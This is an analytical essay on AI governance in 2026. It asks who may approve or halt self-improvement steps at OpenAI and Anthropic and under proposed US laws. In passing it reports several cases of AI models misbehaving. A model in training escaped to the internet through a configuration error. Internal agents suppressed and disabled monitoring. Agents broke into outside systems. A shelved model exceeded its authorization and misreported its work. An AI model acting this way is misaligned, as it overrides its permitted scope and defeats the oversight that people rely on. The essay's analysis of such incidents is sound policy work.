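OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model, for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before it had any Critical model, but the September post still links to the 2025 update. OpenAI did describe the safeguards it thought a Critical model required, and concluded that Astra could go ahead. So the company set the standard at about the same time as it judged whether its own model met it.

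### September 2026: the second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September an AI research model in training exploited a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses, gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Another OpenAI model, which monitors the one in training, detected this. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

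OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Training restarted on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has also built Control Room, a system described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Before a model can respond during a research task, its software must request permission from Control Room, which can stop a task within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests.

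During the pause, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

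Of the four decisions, only shelving GPT-6.1 Astra clearly fell within the power of Kolter's committee, because it was about a release. That decision also did the least to limit self-improvement, because an unreleased model may still help to build the next one.

### Who stopped OpenAI, and who let it start again

OpenAI announced all four decisions in the company's name. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated was responsible for making them. The committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it pushed for any of them.

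No outsider could have overruled OpenAI. The company said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra before deployment, but they could only advise. OpenAI needed no outside consent for the restarts of 28 August and 1 October, and no outsider could have ordered it to resume sooner. The attorneys general could perhaps have tried to enforce the 2025 agreements, but those contain little about training.

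The pauses count in favour of internal approval. OpenAI reacted to the September incident faster than a regulator probably could have, using evidence from its own monitor. It gave up training time and held back a nearly finished model, though no law required it to. The invented example in the first section, in which the developer cares only about its own money, therefore does not describe these decisions well.

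The harder part of the rule is the requirement for "explicit human approval" to continue. OpenAI gave itself that approval twice, under conditions it had written. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before the October restart, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It describes full safety cases, the structured arguments that IDAIS had wanted independent experts to approve, as an "aspirational north star". So OpenAI was still working out what good evidence would look like when it resumed.

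Early in October OpenAI also reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Bonta notes in his lawsuit. An independent approver would have had a serious question to ask about this that week, and might have asked for more than 11 days. The report doesn't prove that the restart was wrong, since OpenAI had cut the models in training off from the internet and may already have fixed the monitoring problem.

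The pauses show that OpenAI's executives will sometimes refuse to continue. They are much weaker evidence that anyone else could stop the executives if they wanted to continue. The main evidence on that is still the board's failure in 2023.

Courts could eventually change this. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, whose restructuring he had accepted a year earlier. He claims that its testing is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive, and he wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any resulting profits. He counts 80 known incidents, and press reports mention an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government system. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A court order could bind OpenAI, which no adviser can do, but Bonta sued four months after the break-in, and a judgment will take longer.

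Also on 16 November, OpenAI agreed to give more outsiders access to its work, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models and their safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, including unfinished models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. This could improve the evidence on self-improvement. According to the essay criticising the threshold, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.5.

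In September, Altman promised embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the November agreements fall short of that promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These are good terms for an audit, but Apollo will not be able to stop a run.

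### A request for common standards

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI admits that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It gives the example of the September pause, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

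The complaint is reasonable. An executive who pauses training cannot tell whether the pause makes the world safer or lets a less careful laboratory catch up. That gives even a conscientious approver a reason to keep pauses short, and makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether 11 days was enough. The complaint may also be convenient for OpenAI, since a common standard would slow its rivals too.

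Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could change as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also propose that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can reliably monitor the model.

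To place the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives the token that actually comes next, at position *i*, a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor scores 1, while a model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter scores 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. OpenAI published how its models' scores have changed over time.

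Perplexity would be a weak basis for approval. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). AI research agents depend on such reasoning, so a model could become much better at improving its successors with little change in its score. InfoCom adds that the published figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

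Under the principle about thresholds, developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards to get approval, but Altman and Brockman do not say who would give it. They write that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and do not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. OpenAI had called for international standards in September, but shared standards could still let every laboratory certify itself.

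## Anthropic: approval under the company's own policy, with a trust that elects directors

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of promises about the tests and safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other leading AI company had a similar document, and rewrote it thoroughly in February 2026. The company also has an unusual body above its board, a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

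### Who approves a step

Under the policy, staff assess what a model can do and whether Anthropic's safeguards would contain it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure Anthropic follows the policy, then decide whether to go ahead. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so on paper Amodei has less freedom to change his own rules than Sam Altman has at OpenAI.

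The second signature adds less independence than it might seem to. Anthropic gave the officer's post first to Sam McCandlish and then, in 2024, to Jared Kaplan, both co-founders. Each holds more than 242 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the price on 30 November 2026, each stake was worth about $24 billion, roughly the same as Amodei's.

The main evidence for these decisions is now a Risk Report, in which Anthropic sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument with access to some unpublished material. Its original review concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the argument, but did not find that the risk was high. An approver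 could have asked for better evidence, but METR could only publish its disagreement.

### The pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if its models were becoming more capable faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place, it would stop training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up.

Semafor reported in February that, under the 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it does have a lead, the policy requires it to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.

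Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. If two developers are equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to pause under this rule, even if both knew that their safeguards were inadequate. Developers are probably also most tempted to cut corners when they are this close.

Anthropic had also departed from an earlier promise. Its 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that by then the company had published only general capability thresholds for level 4, without the detailed warning signs it had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision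 from October 2024.

Anthropic gives a serious reason for dropping the pledge to pause. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The company had hoped its policy would encourage rivals and governments to adopt binding rules, but the US government had not done so. Anthropic replaced the pledge with duties it can perform whatever its rivals do, mainly publishing the Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

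This is the argument from the first section about the downsides of refusal, and it may be correct. But Anthropic decided on its own authority that it was correct, and so released itself from a promise outsiders had relied on.

A rule that the approver can rewrite still has some force, because rewriting it takes a board decision, attracts bad press and may upset employees who joined because of it. The company will probably keep the rule as long as keeping it hurts the business less than rewriting it would. But the cost of a pause grows with the company. In 2023 a few months without training would have cost a start-up some revenue and investment. By 2026 Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing at an expected value of $1.5 trillion. Such a rule is therefore most likely to fail when the models have become capable enough for it to matter.

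Outsiders would also find it hard to enforce the policy in court. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic wrote a separate document for that purpose, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, describes this as one submission for the law and another "for real".

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic picked the first group. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust owns one special share, known as Class T, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell.

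The Class T share lets the trustees elect and remove directors but not veto a training run. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that they also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. The Trust's only other role is to advise the board and the company's leadership.

To stop a run, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to overrule Amodei or replace them with people who would. This could take weeks even if nobody resisted. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a run could easily end before the new directors first met.

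The Trust's majority on the board also depends on a seat it does not fully control. Anthropic describes the Class T directors as a majority, but according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors by itself and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who cannot take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

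If this account is right, the trustees can fill only three of the seven board seats on their own, one short of a majority. That may not matter in an ordinary year, because everyone will agree on a seventh director. But in a dispute over whether to stop a profitable project, the founders could keep the deciding director in place against the trustees' wishes.

### What the stock market listing changed

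Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Before the sale, it gave its seven co-founders a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They hold it through a company called Founder LLC, and each has one vote in deciding how to use it. Public investors can own most of the company's economic value and still be outvoted on all of these matters.

The listing therefore did not hand approval to the stock market, and it probably strengthened the founders more than the Trust. Because the Trust formally controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. As a result, a founder can help choose the seventh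 director.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so by law its directors must weigh the public interest as well as shareholders' profits. It told investors that it might therefore delay or abandon opportunities. That makes it harder for a shareholder to sue over a pause, but does not oblige the directors to order one.

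The founders now have more to lose in public. A 10% fall in the share price would cost Amodei about $2.4 billion on paper, although all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The trustees would lose nothing, but they are also furthest from the decision.

### What METR could see, and what it could do

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may publicly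 say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These six are embedded evaluators, a team Amodei had promised to admit in September, partly so that outsiders could verify the company's safety commitments. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to stop, while METR reports to the public and has no such authority behind it.

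Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which worries some experts, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR takes donations and no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator that reports harsh findings risks losing that access, which it needs for its other work.

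METR's study of the speed-up at Anthropic, published on 5 November, was a separate project that began before the embedded team arrived. METR examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

To measure the speed-up, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, which gave the figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

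Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

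Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in its published safety report on Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR's figure was higher because it also counted models that Anthropic had not released. A regulator that saw only released products would have underestimated the speed-up.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redactions to the report, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second point is a problem for any public system of approval, because the evidence an approver needs about self-improvement is close to a set of instructions for achieving it. A licensing regulator could read that evidence in confidence, but the public has to trust METR's judgement.

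The finding also raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had. The October 2024 version of the RSP defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within one year. Anthropic measured progress by effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It estimated average growth at 35 times a year, so the threshold was growth of 35², or roughly 1,000 times, in one year.

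It is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR found about two years' progress in one, which appears to match it, but METR measured benchmark scores and compared them with a later and possibly slower period. McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, so Anthropic would decide the question itself, though METR could disagree.

### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

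In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explained why he had come to favour slowing AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over large parts of the internet. He wanted companies to accept embedded evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek a global arrangement. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

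On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced two delays that Anthropic will impose on itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The company calls this "an experiment" and may lengthen the wait.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no safety incident prompted the delay. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress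 by January.

Only the pretraining delay involves approval, because somebody at Anthropic has to judge in January whether the company is ready. The 14-day wait ends automatically, and the model can then start helping to build its successor even if nobody has decided that this is safe. Evaluators could use the two weeks to look for problems, but that is a short time, and METR's report on the speed-up took 11 weeks.

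The wait also delays research by less than its full length, because Anthropic can keep working with its previous model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one. Fourteen days of work with the old model would then take about 11.7 days with the new one, so Anthropic would lose about 2.3 days. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Without an extension, Anthropic would lose 10 to 15 days. A larger jump between models would increase the loss.

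In Burtsev's epidemic model, a wait probably does not change the reproduction number. It lengthens the time between generations, so a process with a reproduction number above 1 still grows, but more slowly.

To apply the rule, Anthropic will have to judge which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities. A better method for detecting mistakes in an AI agent's code, for example, could count as safety work and also make the agent a better programmer.

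Neither delay is a fixed commitment. Amodei describes them as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, the company can drop them more easily than it dropped its pledge to pause, which required changing its policy.

### The critics, and the case for small steps

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the 14-day wait is nearly worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic past the point where it could still stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay disaster by 84 days. He also assumes that no progress happens during the waits, so by his own reasoning 84 days is generous. With the invented 20% figure above, the delay would be about two weeks.

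Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but will not do so unless his competitors have to do the same. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. This is persuasive if Anthropic's stopping would delay the danger. If OpenAI or another developer would reach the same point at about the same time, stopping might achieve little beyond sending a warning. Häggström thinks that warning matters a lot, and supports a unilateral stop partly to raise awareness.

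Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He points to the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out he was wrong. This is a serious gap for an approver, because outsiders cannot tell whether Amodei would refuse a step unless they know what evidence would change his mind.

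Mowshowitz is more positive about the evaluators, though he thinks they still have less access than an employee would. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments will mean much unless someone independent decides what goes into them and whether they are good enough.

Anthropic answers that small voluntary steps show what a law could require. In the wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", one company adopts a good practice, and job candidates, customers and the press then push its rivals to match it. The embedded evaluators are his best example. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, and OpenAI promised to match it. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed that month, leading AI companies advocated similar steps. OpenAI's version was weaker than it had promised, but OpenAI probably would not have let outsiders in so soon if Anthropic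 had not gone first.

The 14-day wait could help lawmakers in a similar way. They would need workable definitions of "frontier model" and "capability research", and a way to check compliance. Anthropic will have to define both terms to apply its own rule, and METR's embedded team is well placed to check whether the company follows it. If METR published its findings, Congress would have some evidence about whether a longer wait was enforceable.

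The experiment will be less useful for predicting whether companies would tolerate the longer wait. A company that can easily wait two weeks may still fight a law that imposes 90 days, and other companies may point to Anthropic's 14 days as the reasonable standard. Amodei does not present Anthropic's steps as a substitute for legislation, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

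## The United States: a voluntary accord, state laws and proposals for a federal approver

Amodei is asking for a kind of law that the United States does not have. As of 1 December 2026, no federal or state authority appears to have the power to approve or refuse a self-improvement step before a company takes it. The country has a voluntary accord between the White House and the largest developers, a voluntary testing scheme for models that are good at hacking, and some state laws on disclosure. Members of Congress have proposed much more, including a cabinet department that would issue permits, but none of it has become law.

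### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

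- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

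The accord covers training, which most American proposals leave out, but it does not let any outsider refuse a step. Business Standard points out that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so each company presumably picks its own auditor, as Anthropic picked METR. The auditor reports to the board committee. The committee might claim that fixing a problem includes stopping a training run, but the accord's wording is about as unclear on this as Delaware's terms are for OpenAI's committee.

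OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety and had promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord may have meant more change for companies that had less in place.

The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and his administration has not said how it will check whether the companies comply, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The signatories did agree that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

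A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. California's lawsuit against OpenAI claims that the company's safety promises were deceptive, and a prosecutor could try the same argument against a company that signed the accord and ignored it. Such a case would punish a broken promise only after the fact, and a company could avoid the risk by promising less.

### Thirty days of access before release

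The federal government's testing scheme comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May. He said he didn't want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China, according to *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026).

Under the scheme, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access.

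Even a developer that joins the scheme does not have to wait for anyone's consent, and the scheme would miss most self-improvement. It covers only hacking, so a model that was very good at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days also count back from a release, so a company could use an unreleased model to build its successor without triggering the 30-day period.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This stops officials from gradually turning the voluntary scheme into a compulsory one. Congress could still create a licensing system, because an executive order cannot limit its powers.

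### What the states require

State legislatures have mostly chosen to require disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework, notes that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. Anthropic supported these laws but now argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks. So state officials should learn something about AI agents that build other AI systems, even if the company never releases those agents.

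The official cannot refuse anything. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish its framework or does not follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the rules a company writes for itself some legal force, but the company may change them if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum penalty is also less than a millionth of Anthropic's value when it listed.

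New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Even under the original ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have challenged that judgment later.

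As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have had a defence in some lawsuits over harm that its models caused. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, proposed a similar arrangement that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. In his version, developers that choose to join get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

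Certification of this kind can be stricter than disclosure, because a private body can withhold its certificate. But it is not approval, since an uncertified developer may carry on. The reward, protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse, also suits released products better than self-improvement, because it is worth little for a model that has no customers.

Congress might also override the state laws. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would have done so, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep more protective laws. Amodei also says that federal law should be a floor, although Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports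 that a draft bill of Anthropic's that became known in October would have overridden state laws. None of the state laws discussed here requires approval, so overriding them would not remove an approval requirement.

### Bills that would create a federal approver

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would be banned from deploying them without taking part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. They would not have to pass the tests, and the ban would not cover training. The bill leaves decisions about superintelligence to a later plan, in which the department would give Congress options for preventing or managing it, including nationalization.

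The senators' draft of September 2026 went further in one respect. Stan reports that the negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would have 15 days to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

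These are serious penalties, but the bill would probably not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and that cost more than $100 million to train, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. At least one of the models in the break-in was unreleased, and OpenAI was testing it at the time. A shutdown order also comes after something has gone wrong. It would be a useful addition to an approval rule, but a poor substitute for one if the problem is a loss of control, because the company might no longer be able to shut the system down.

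Two proposals from the left would create real approvers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which she has published as a framework but not introduced, would require every AI company to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. A new federal authority would charter smaller companies, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. But a charter every ten years is a very coarse control on self-improvement, because a company may train several models in one season.

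The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, is much closer to the approval rule that IDAIS wanted. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and have complete access to developers' data centres and other systems. Its secretary would define "advanced" and could change the threshold. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Casar wants a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control, so the department could license only work below that line.

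| Proposal | Who would decide | What it would control | Does it reach training or internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Deployment without taking part in federal tests | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Systems on offer to others, after an incident | Barely |
| National AI Charter Act (framework) | A new charter authority, or Congress for the largest companies | The right to operate, and release of high-risk systems | Only through the charter |
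| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Work on "advanced" AI | Yes |

The November midterm elections made some of this more likely. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators even if all their own members agreed.

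Wiblin thinks Congress could more easily pass popular measures such as incident reporting and kill switches, or attach AI rules to must-pass bills, than create a permit system. Trump could still change his mind, since his Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is studying the federal response. It has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, so they are due early in 2027.

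### Amodei's five principles

The outline that Amodei published on 30 November is more detailed on self-improvement than any of these bills except perhaps the last. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists its five elements, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the text:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
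2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who could come from the government or from licensed private organisations.
4. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a "qualified agency" could lengthen it substantially.
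5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and block the training or deployment of models that passed a threshold without them.

The fourth element resembles Anthropic's own 14-day wait but adds a public authority. In June, Amodei already wanted mandatory tests for automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but the wait goes well beyond testing.

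Most of these powers are vetoes. If the agency does nothing, a developer can go ahead under a veto but not under an approval requirement. The wait works like a veto because it ends after 60 or 90 days unless the agency acts. The fifth element could become an approval requirement if Congress made a developer show the agency its safeguards and get a decision before passing a threshold. Under the looser reading, the developer would judge for itself that it had met the requirements, and the agency would step in if it disagreed. The outline contains no thresholds, so a great deal depends on how Congress would write this part.

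This choice matters because Amodei's example of a qualified agency, according to Diario TI, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. ABC News reports that CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research.

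CAISSI cannot order a company to do anything. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a unit that evaluates models and takes part in the administration's voluntary testing scheme. It may not be very independent either. CNA, citing The Information, reports that the administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to two of the president's advisers.

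An agency in this condition would let nearly everything through if it had a veto, whereas requiring its approval would hold nearly everything up until Congress gave it more staff. Under an approval requirement, developers would therefore have a strong reason to want a competent regulator, and might even pay for one. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviewers in return for faster decisions. I think this is a good argument for approval over a veto, although companies might instead spend the money on lobbying Congress to repeal the law.

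### The case for letting the companies police themselves

The administration's main argument is that control would do harm. When Trump signed the June order, the White House said that overseeing all new models would be "government overreach" with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The order attributes American leadership in AI to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. In this view, the accord is better than a regulator because the companies understand their systems, can change their methods quickly, and have a commercial interest in being trusted.

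OpenAI's quick reaction to the September incident is some evidence for this, and no official at CAISSI could have matched it.

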